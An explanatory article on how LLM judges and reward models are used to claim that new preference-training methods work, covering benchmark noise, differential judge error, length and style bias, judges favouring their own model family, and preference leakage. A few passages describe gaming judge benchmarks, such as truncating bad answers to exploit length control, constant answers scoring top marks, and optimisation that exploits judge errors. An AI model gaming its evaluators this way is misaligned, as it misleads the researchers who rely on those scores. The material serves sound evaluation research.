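# LLM judges and reward models as evidence that a new training method works

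## What a judge score is and what papers infer from it

A judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Researchers with a new training method have to show that it produces a better chatbot than the old method does. This is easy for arithmetic, because a program can check the answers. But a request to explain inflation to a child has no answer key, and paying people to read thousands of explanations is slow and expensive. So researchers ask a judge which chatbot's answer is better and publish how often it picks the new one's.

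Language models have only recently become common as judges in research on text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 compared its verdicts with people's. The sample covers dialogue, translation and summaries in general, so these figures describe the wider field better than they describe research on training methods.

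### How a training paper is built

*LSC-DPO*, a paper from October 2026, shows the usual pattern. Qu, Han and colleagues start with Llama-3-8B, a small open model that can continue a text but has not learned to converse. They first train it on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, one of them marked as better.

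The standard way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair it computes a margin m, which measures how much more the policy (the model in training) favours the better answer than the SFT model did. Training minimises

−log σ(βm)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed coefficient. As the margin grows, the pair's weight in the next update, σ(−βm), falls towards zero, and the policy learns less and less from it. The new method adjusts β during training so that this weight stays near a target.

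The baseline is plain DPO, and the new method is DPO with a moving β. Each system compared is called an arm. This study has ten other arms: nine rival methods and the SFT model. Every arm answers the same 805 prompts from the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2. A judge compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the arm's answer. The SFT model won 3.7%, DPO 17.7% and the new method 21.1%. These figures are low because GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model. After a statistical adjustment for answer length, DPO won 19.2% and the new method 22.7%. On a second benchmark, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, DPO scored 6.6 and the new method scored 6.9, level with two of the rivals. A repeat with another base model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results.

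Qu and colleagues conclude from this that their method "consistently improves over DPO". An appendix tests other capabilities, but the main comparison uses only judges.

### Two kinds of judge, two jobs

A reward model is a judge trained on preference data to output one number per answer. Researchers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's number, and fit r to the recorded choices. An LLM judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, given written instructions for grading.

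A judge can score answers pointwise, one at a time, or pairwise, two side by side. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that reward models score each answer separately, and the higher score counts as the preference. LLM judges can work either way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so pairwise comparison can require many judgments. Pointwise grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences, and the grades tend to shift when the judge changes. A judge can also use a reference solution, which helps where answers are right or wrong. On ten maths questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately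 beforehand.

A training judge supplies the scores or labels that shape the policy, and an evaluation judge supplies the scores in the results table. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) points out that the literature uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for both. Readers therefore have to check which one a paper means. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B to curate the policy's training data, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 to evaluate the result. When one model does both jobs, training has already pushed the policy towards outputs that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

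### The three benchmarks

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues observed in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) that many training papers report results only or mainly on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | What papers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | Compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's and outputs the probability that the arm's is better | Average probability as a win rate, raw and adjusted for length |
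| MT-Bench | 80 questions of two turns each, in eight categories | Grades each turn from 1 to 10 | Mean of the 160 grades |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from real users | Compares each answer with an older GPT-4's on a five-point scale, in both orders | Win rate with a confidence interval |

A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent. *Less Data, Better Alignment* reports that one DPO-trained model wins 95.7% of 805 comparisons against text-davinci-003, which was released in 2022.

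The benchmarks spread partly because they were cheap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, puts the cost of evaluating one model at about $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on either of the others. A lab that saves a dozen versions of a model during training can score them all on Arena-Hard for about $240. *RainbowPO* (2024), itself a training paper, describes the first AlpacaEval as "fast, cheap, replicable, and validated against 20K human annotations".

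Evidence that LLM judges agree with people mattered as much as their price. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Later work compared the judges' overall rankings of models with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported a rank correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval and the Arena, and 0.98 after adjusting AlpacaEval for length. Li and colleagues got 98.6% for Arena-Hard after adjusting both rankings for style.

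Those numbers made it reasonable to adopt the benchmarks, and papers still use all three in 2026. But in the data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other, and around 70% of the time when the two were close. This should have prompted more caution in training research, where most comparisons are between close models. These models share a base model and often the data, and differ in one term of a formula.

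### From a higher win rate to a more useful model

A win rate describes how one judge responded to some answers. Papers usually want to claim something larger. Feuer and colleagues noticed that the abstracts of papers resting solely or mainly on judge benchmarks promise better reasoning, more accurate responses and less harm. Sometimes the step is short. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that its method gains 4.7% in average win rate over the best alternative, with GPT-4 as judge, and takes this to demonstrate that the method is effective. (The average covers some losses. On summaries of Reddit posts, with one pair of models, DPO on human labels stays ahead by 55.7% to 52.8%.)

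To get from "the win rate rose" to "the method makes models more useful", a reader has to grant four premises:

1. The difference is not noise.
2. The judge errs alike on both arms.
3. What the judge prefers stands for usefulness, meaning how well the answers serve the people or tasks the paper names.
4. The new method caused the difference, and not longer answers, other data or more tuning.

If the difference between two arms is noise, there is nothing to explain, and another run may reverse their order. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2 for its new method, against 24.60% for DPO, and presents this as part of a new best result. On 805 prompts, that lead is between four and five prompts. If each prompt were a plain win or loss, a win rate near 25% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of prompts alone, and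 the difference between two independent arms would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The true error is smaller, because both arms answer the same prompts and the judge gives probabilities, but it is probably still larger than the half-point lead. The method's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, 32.6% to 28.9%, is better evidence.

*AdaDPO* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result. Its method scores 41.5% on Arena-Hard against DPO's 42.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals, and 8.03 on MT-Bench against DPO's 8.01. The paper treats neither gap as a real difference. This caution is especially justified for MT-Bench. When Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models, the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, and only 22.6% on MT-Bench. Even a good interval of this kind accounts only for the choice of prompts. Retraining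 with another random seed gives a somewhat different model, and few tables show how different.

### When the judge errs more on one arm

Using more prompts reduces noise but does not correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one arm of the comparison than on the other.

Treat the judge as a pass-or-fail examiner. Each answer is good or bad by some reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as closer to the truth than the judge: human labels, say, or exact answers. Let q be the share of an arm's answers that are good. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that it accepts. Then the judge accepts a share

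p = q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR

of the arm's answers. A paper reports p, and the reader wants to know q.

In an invented example, 55% of a new method's answers are good, compared with 60% of the baseline's. The judge accepts the same share of good answers from both. But the new method's bad answers are harder to catch, perhaps because they sound more confident, and the judge accepts 45% of them, compared with 20% of the baseline's bad answers.

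| | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers, q | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Good answers accepted, TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad answers accepted, FPR | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of good answers, q·TPR | 0.540 | 0.495 |
| Contribution of bad answers, (1 − q)·FPR | 0.080 | 0.2025 |
| Acceptance rate, p | 0.62 | about 0.70 |

The worse method wins by almost eight points. Adding more prompts can make the confidence interval arbitrarily narrow, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the winning method is better.

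This is differential error: judge error that is larger, or leans another way, for one arm than for the other. Ordinary error is much less dangerous. Suppose TPR and FPR are the same for both arms. The formula can be rewritten as p = FPR + q·(TPR − FPR), and when one arm's p is subtracted from the other's, the lone FPR cancels:

p(new) − p(baseline) = (TPR − FPR) · (q(new) − q(baseline))

The factor TPR − FPR is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate. For any judge in between, the reported gap is smaller than the true one and has the same sign. In the example, an FPR of 0.20 on both arms turns the true gap of −5 points into −3.5. A very lenient judge, with an FPR of 0.45 on both arms, turns it into −2.25. The baseline still wins, but noise can more easily hide a gap of that size. When the error rates are the same on both arms, the order reverses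 only if the judge accepts bad answers more often than good ones.

With unequal error, two more terms appear:

p(new) − p(baseline) = (TPR − FPR)·(q(new) − q(baseline)) + q(new)·ΔTPR + (1 − q(new))·ΔFPR

The first bracket uses the baseline's rates, and Δ is the new arm's rate minus the baseline's. In the example, the true gap contributes −3.5 points and the extra leniency +11.25, giving the reported +7.75. Much less extra leniency would still reverse the order. With everything else as in the table, the two arms tie when the judge accepts about 28% of the new method's bad answers, up from 20%. The leniency term is also multiplied by 1 − q, so the more bad answers an arm gives, the more it gains from a judge that misses them.

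Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same algebra applies to win rates. Here q is the share of prompts on which people would prefer the arm's answer to its opponent's. TPR is how often the judge picks the arm's answer when people would, and FPR is how often it does so when people would not.

There is good evidence that judges sometimes err similarly enough on all arms to rank them correctly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and compared various judges with human markers. Two of the cruder judges were Mistral 7B, a small model, and a program that only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the reply. On a scale of agreement that corrects for chance and puts perfection at 100, they scored 66 and 64, while individual people scored about 96 against the human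 majority. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, as well as GPT-4 Turbo's did, because a judge that is too strict with every model can still rank the models correctly. This is the strongest argument for using judges to rank methods, and it should be taken seriously. However, the nine models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and the large gaps between them made them easier to rank. One judge in the same study, Gemma 2B, also scored some models above the human marks and others well below them.

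Fiedler gives a case where the order reversed. Two models of similar strength, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions with their reasoning written out. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. A judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. It passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Gemma 3 therefore led by 4.8 points on accuracy but trailed by 12.7 points on the judge's scores, and the 95% confidence interval for that deficit excluded zero.

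In this case, the judge reversed the order of the two models mostly because of how it graded correct answers. It passed similar shares of their wrong answers (65% for Gemma 3 and 61% for Qwen), but it passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, rejected Gemma 3's correct answers at the same rate and also reversed the order. Some of these rejections may have been fair criticism, since the reference standard checked only the final letter, and an answer can reach the right letter through thin reasoning. Even so, anyone who used these judges to learn which model answers more biology questions correctly would have picked the wrong one.

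A judge's errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored both models near 70% when their true scores were near 30%, but the gap between its two scores was almost exactly right.

Qu and colleagues give a more direct warning about training methods in an appendix. Earlier papers used Arena-Hard with a version of GPT-4 as judge that OpenAI has since retired. Qu and colleagues took the models released with one of those papers, which introduced SimPO, and scored them again on the original Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as judge. The SFT model, which had no preference training, came first with 26.4%. All eight preference-trained models scored lower, with SimPO at 20.1%, DPO at 16.3% and the lowest at 7.7%. In the SimPO paper's main results for the same base model, six of these eight methods, all except ORPO and SLiC-HF, beat SFT on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The earlier Arena-Hard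 reports also ranked the methods in a quite different order.

The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so noise does not explain why the two judges ranked the arms differently. If each judge's error rate were the same on every arm, and both did better than chance by the same standard, they would agree on the order, apart from noise. So unless something in the set-up other than the judge also changed, at least one judge's error rate differed between arms, or the judges were rewarding different things. Qu and colleagues concluded only that old and new Arena-Hard results may not be comparable, and relied on the other two benchmarks. It would be useful to know how GPT-4.1 would score the AlpacaEval answers.

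### Preference, usefulness and cause

Even if a judge reproduced human votes without error, its scores would support a claim about usefulness only if votes measure usefulness. Zheng and colleagues asserted that they do, calling human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in open-ended conversation. This is plausible for casual chat, because an assistant that people prefer talking to is serving them better in at least one sense. But Zheng and colleagues also admit that their single score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity and largely neglects safety.

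"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" shows how much a single score can hide. It compares two versions of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on about 3,000 selected conversations and the other on a far larger set. GPT-4 rated them almost equally on MT-Bench, at 5.95 and 6.00, but they scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The small set taught the model to answer in a way that GPT-4 rated about as highly, but added little knowledge. The two models may be equally useful to someone who wants pleasant conversation, but hardly to a student checking facts.

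Feuer and colleagues found a similarly loose relationship among eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have fixed answers. Eight models is a small sample. The Arena's human votes did not track the fixed-answer tests closely either (0.65 and 0.68), so part of the gap comes from measuring preference rather than from using LLM judges. Yang and colleagues looked at papers that checked a judge against people and found that agreement was moderately high on overall quality but weak on usefulness for a particular task, the quality many training papers name in their titles. If this premise fails, a paper's result still holds as a finding about which outputs the judge scores highly, but its headline misdescribes that result.

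The last premise is that the method caused the higher score. Even if the increase is real and the judge is right about it, something other than the method may have caused it. The best-known alternative is answer length. Dubois and colleagues took a single GPT-4 model and changed only the instruction about how much to write. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when they asked for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. A training method that happens to make answers longer can gain some of that increase without improving anything else.

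Data are easier to hold fixed, and in their main comparison Qu and colleagues trained every arm on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They also tested whether varying β in other ways would work as well as their own rule. Three schedules fixed in advance had length-adjusted scores between 19.1% and 20.3%, compared with 19.2% for plain DPO and 22.7% for their rule, so varying β does not by itself explain the gain.

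Tuning effort is harder for readers to see. Most methods have settings to choose, and authors know their own method best. The paper by Qu and colleagues lists eight target levels and three activation thresholds for the new method, while on the Anthropic-HH dataset the method's two closest rivals ran at the values recommended in their own papers. Qu and colleagues narrowed their choice on separate data before the AlpacaEval run, which limits the advantage from tuning. *AdaDPO* is more even-handed because it reports each method's best result from the same 16 combinations of settings.

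The number of attempts matters because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 16 settings were equally good, and each measured win rate had an independent error of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. In practice, the inflation is smaller because all settings face the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. But a baseline run once at someone else's recommended setting gets no such increase, and many published leads are no larger than a point or two.

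## How judges' preferences for style and length change comparisons

A judge can rate two answers with the same facts differently because one is longer, has more bullet points or sounds friendlier. If a training method changes how a model writes, the judge may make more errors on one arm of the comparison than on the other, even if neither model trained on the judge's scores.

On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a win rate of 34.9% against GPT-4 Turbo, while an older GPT-4 had 15.8%. The Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long on average. When Dubois and colleagues adjusted for length, using the same answers and verdicts, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and the older GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

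### Judge scores against tests with fixed answers

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues tested whether training that raises judge scores also raises scores on tests with fixed answers. They used Arena-Hard for the judge scores and combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") for the others. SOS-Bench has about 152,000 items on world knowledge (including maths, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety. The two kinds of score often disagreed, as the loose correlations between them across eight leading models had suggested.

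Adding DPO to a Llama-3-8B model that had been through SFT on Magpie, a set of about 450,000 machine-written conversations, more than doubled its Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8. Its SOS-Bench results were mixed. Safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9, but world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, with an error of half a point either way. Instruction following rose from 36.6 to 38.5, which may be noise, since the error was over three points. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard score would conclude that DPO had made the model much more useful, but the SOS-Bench results suggest that it made the model safer and slightly less likely to answer questions correctly, which may suit a public chatbot better than a homework helper.

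Feuer and colleagues repeated this with two other SFT datasets, and both times DPO raised the judge score and lowered world knowledge. They also trained one of these models, which had learned from the UltraChat conversations, with five different preference methods:

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
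| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |

The judge ranks the five methods in nearly the reverse of their order on world knowledge and instruction following. IPO has the best judge score but comes last on both. ORPO comes first on both but is fourth on Arena-Hard, and it has the worst safety score. Many of these gaps are too small to trust, and another table in the same paper gives different figures for two of the scores (9.2 for the SFT model on Arena-Hard and 48.5 for DPO on safety). Still, a researcher who chose a method by its Arena-Hard score would pick a different one than a researcher who went by world knowledge or instruction following.

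Feuer and colleagues edited answers from the DPO-trained Magpie model and had GPT-4o-mini score them again, with instructions that listed correctness as a criterion. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone without changing the facts lowered it by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%.

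This comparison is a little unfair to the judge. Changing one fact leaves most of an answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. Most people would reject an obnoxious assistant too. Another result has a similar weakness. When four judges graded answers on separate criteria, their style grades correlated almost perfectly with their overall verdicts (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness. But each judge gave all its grades together, so a good overall impression could have raised the style grade, rather than good style improving the overall verdict.

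Newer judges are probably better at catching plain errors. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers in which one was right and the other was wrong but came with citations and source labels. The judges chose the right answer at least 93% of the time. But a wrong final answer is easier to spot than one wrong fact in a long explanation, so this result does not establish how well current judges would do on Feuer and colleagues' edits.

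The older study is also limited because it relied on one judge benchmark and used small models in its training experiments. It measured helpfulness by instruction following and honesty by world knowledge, although a model that scores well on world knowledge can still mislead people. The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-made preference labels, so training may already have moved the models towards answers that an AI judge prefers. Feuer and colleagues warned against assuming that every judge benchmark has the same biases.

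LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the operators of Chatbot Arena, raises a broader objection by pointing out that people care about an answer's style as well as its content. A clear layout helps a reader find the step they need, and SOS-Bench gives no credit for that. A judge can reasonably reward clear layout if the claim is that people will like the new model more. It is a problem if a paper uses the same score to claim better reasoning or accuracy.

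### How length control works

The adjustment by Dubois and colleagues estimates what an arm's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the opponent's. They fit a formula to the judge's recorded verdicts:

P(arm wins) = σ(a + φ·tanh(d/s) + c·γ)

- a is the arm's general advantage over the opponent in the judge's verdicts.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers to a prompt, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
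- φ is the effect of length on the verdicts for this arm.
- γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the opponent, and c is how much that difficulty matters for this arm.

The function tanh flattens out at both ends, so making a very long answer even longer adds little.

Dubois and colleagues first use all the models on the leaderboard to estimate γ for each prompt. They then fit a, φ and c separately for each model, so adding a model does not change the other models' scores. Finally, they set d to zero, calculate each model's predicted chance of winning on each of the 805 prompts, and average these chances.

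In an invented example, a is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the arm's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. Without the prompt term, the arm's predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. Removing the length term as well lowers it to σ(−0.4), or 40%, which changes a predicted win into a predicted loss.

Length control clearly reduces the reward for padding. The GPT-4 model whose raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on how much detail the prompt requested, had adjusted win rates between 41.9% and 51.6%. For the open-weight model Mixtral, the range shrank from 11 points to less than one. But the older GPT-4's adjusted win rate still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%, a difference of 12 points, compared with 14 before the adjustment. Some of this difference may reflect a real benefit of detail. But most published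 leads are much smaller than 12 points, so a lead of two or three points could still be partly due to length after the adjustment. The improved match with Chatbot Arena is also uncertain, because it is based on only 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

Length control can create a new way to cheat. If someone cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute those losses to shortness and predict that the model would win at equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a constant answer unrelated to the questions can get top scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

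Judges also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested five judges on padded answers. Three preferred the padding, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the longer one 88% to 100% of the time. So a training method that makes answers wordier may score higher with one judge and slightly lower with another.

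### Style control and what it may remove

LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes. Chatbot Arena normally gives each model a strength and fits those strengths so that σ(strength of A − strength of B) matches how often voters prefer A to B. Style control adds terms for the differences between two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the total for the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together, and the new ranking uses only the strengths.

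Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. People cast these votes, so a judge that agreed perfectly with them would have had the same preferences. Arena-Hard has since adopted this adjustment for its LLM judges. *JudgeArena* (2026), which presents a framework for running such benchmarks, lists control for length and formatting as part of Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version with 750 prompts.

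These regressions can remove real quality along with padding. If a new method teaches a model to show its working, its maths answers may become both longer and more often correct. The regression then attributes some of the wins that came from correctness to length, so adjusting for length removes part of a real improvement. LMSYS gives this example as a limitation of its analysis. Emotional tone presents the same problem. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the regression to emojis and positive or negative tone, and acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better.

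The adjusted win rate is an estimate for answers of equal length, which the model never wrote. No statistical method can avoid this problem if the only data are the verdicts and the answers the model did write. Reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together is more informative. If a method leads on both, simple padding is an unlikely explanation. If it leads only on the raw win rate, someone has to read the longer answers to find out whether the extra text helps.

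### When a debiased judge stops choosing

Another approach is to tell the judge to ignore style. Zhao and colleagues tested this on citations by adding source labels or blocks of evidence to one of two answers with the same content. Without a warning to ignore style, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the additions 85.8% of the time on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Stricter instructions suppressed this preference, and the judges increasingly called a tie, which is correct when the content is the same.

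The judges had trouble with pairs that differed moderately in quality. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the plain answer's reasoning was complete, while the answer with citations left out or weakened a step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs. When told to put correctness first, Claude picked the better answer in 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and the rest were ties. Under the strictest instructions, which Zhao and colleagues meant as a stress test, these two judges picked it only 11% to 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5's rate fell from 100% to 2%.

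If a benchmark counts each tie as half a win, GPT-5.5's verdicts would give the better answers a win rate of about 51% instead of 100%. A moderate improvement would look like no improvement. Researchers could easily miss this problem because the same judges still recognised plainly wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues restored most of the judges' lost ability to tell better answers from worse ones by judging in two steps. First, one call to the model records each answer's conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, but leaves out the citations. A separate call then compares the records. With this method, the commercial judges picked the better answer at least 97% of the time, at more than five times the cost. The first step already does some of the judging when it notes missing support, so the improvement does not come purely from hiding the citations.

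### Judges and answers from their own family

Judges may also favour answers written by themselves or by related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers, which were shuffled and had the models' names hidden. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

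All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Each place gained means beating one more of seven rivals, so this bias adds about 17 percentage points to a model's win rate. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

The comparison has every judge evaluate the same answers, so it doesn't penalize a model for ranking its own answers highly when they are good. But the other judges are not a reference standard. A model may write and grade medical answers by criteria that differ from the majority's, and only clinicians could tell whether its criteria are worse.

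Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that simpler measurements exaggerate self-preference. A judge often has to compare answers to questions it got wrong itself, and it may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it. About half of the earlier findings they reproduced were no longer statistically significant. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6%, but this was only 4.9 points higher than for the other model's answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability was 43.5% and the difference was 22.9 points.

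Newer judges also differ in whether their raw scores favor their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher than that of others, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that apparent self-preference disappears after controlling for other differences.

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, however, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, whether the others placed those answers high or low. Confusion on hard questions does not easily explain this, because a judge that ranked answers at random would tend to push strong answers, including its own, down towards the middle. Some self-preference therefore seems real in current models, at least in medicine, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

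In training research, the judge is seldom one of the models being compared, so its bias towards other models from its own family matters more than its bias towards its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models, with no judge assessing its own answers. Each family got more support from its own judge than from the other judges. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in an AlpacaEval top ten. Human labels for a subset of the answers did not account for the preference. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiar phrasing may therefore explain much of the effect, although Awuni and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

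AlpacaEval compares each arm's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. If the judge favours its own answers, the win rates of both the baseline and the new method fall, but their order may not change. Dubois and colleagues had three different judges rank five models and got the same order each time, and two of the judges ranked other models above themselves. A judge's preference for its own model family is a bigger problem when it helps one arm, for instance because the new method makes the model write more like the judge.

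### Preference leakage

Training data can make a model's style resemble the judge's. Researchers often train a smaller model on answers written by a strong model, and the smaller model picks up the strong model's style. If the same strong model, or a related one, later acts as the judge, it may reward that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

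In "Preference Leakage", GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral 7B (the "student") was trained on each model's answers. The models that wrote the answers then judged the students in pairs. The paper's leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates both judges give that student, and expresses the excess as a percentage of that average. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If those two students were otherwise equally good, each judge would prefer its own by about 62% to 38%, so changing the judge would change the winner.

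The effect did not appear for every pair of models. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, and the pattern was the same with a larger student model. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama rate similar kinds of writing highly, while Gemini favors a different kind. If so, using a judge from another company does not guarantee a neutral verdict, and using a related one does not always cause harm.

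Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training data. It was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. Leakage also fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the strong models only chose between pairs of answers for DPO, instead of writing answers for SFT. That is reassuring for research on preference training, but with two equally good students, 5.2% still means a verdict of about 53% to 47%, and many papers report leads no larger than that.

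If every arm trains on the same data, leakage may raise all their scores by similar amounts. The comparison becomes unsafe when the new method is trained on new data from a model in the judge's family and the baseline on older data from elsewhere, because the method may then get credit for an advantage that came from the data's style. Mixing in other data reduces leakage only in proportion. Li, Sun and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of data from the related model, with no safe threshold.

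Much of this preference comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits without changing their meaning, the preference score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (with a newer Gemini as one of the judges). Comparisons with human labels suggest that the preference includes mistakes. GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers from models trained on its output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Changing the prompt did not help, but calibrating the judge on separate examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

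The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer is not a dependable check for bias. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart identified the right student 82% of the time. Authors can state which models wrote or labelled their data so that readers don't have to guess, but many developers of the models they build on do not disclose this.

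## What happens when a model is optimised against its judge

A judge's errors usually do more harm when researchers have trained or selected one arm for high scores from that judge, because this favours answers the judge overrates as well as good ones. Optimisation pressure means training or selecting answers for high judge scores. Judge exploitation is a rise in score caused by the judge's errors rather than better answers.

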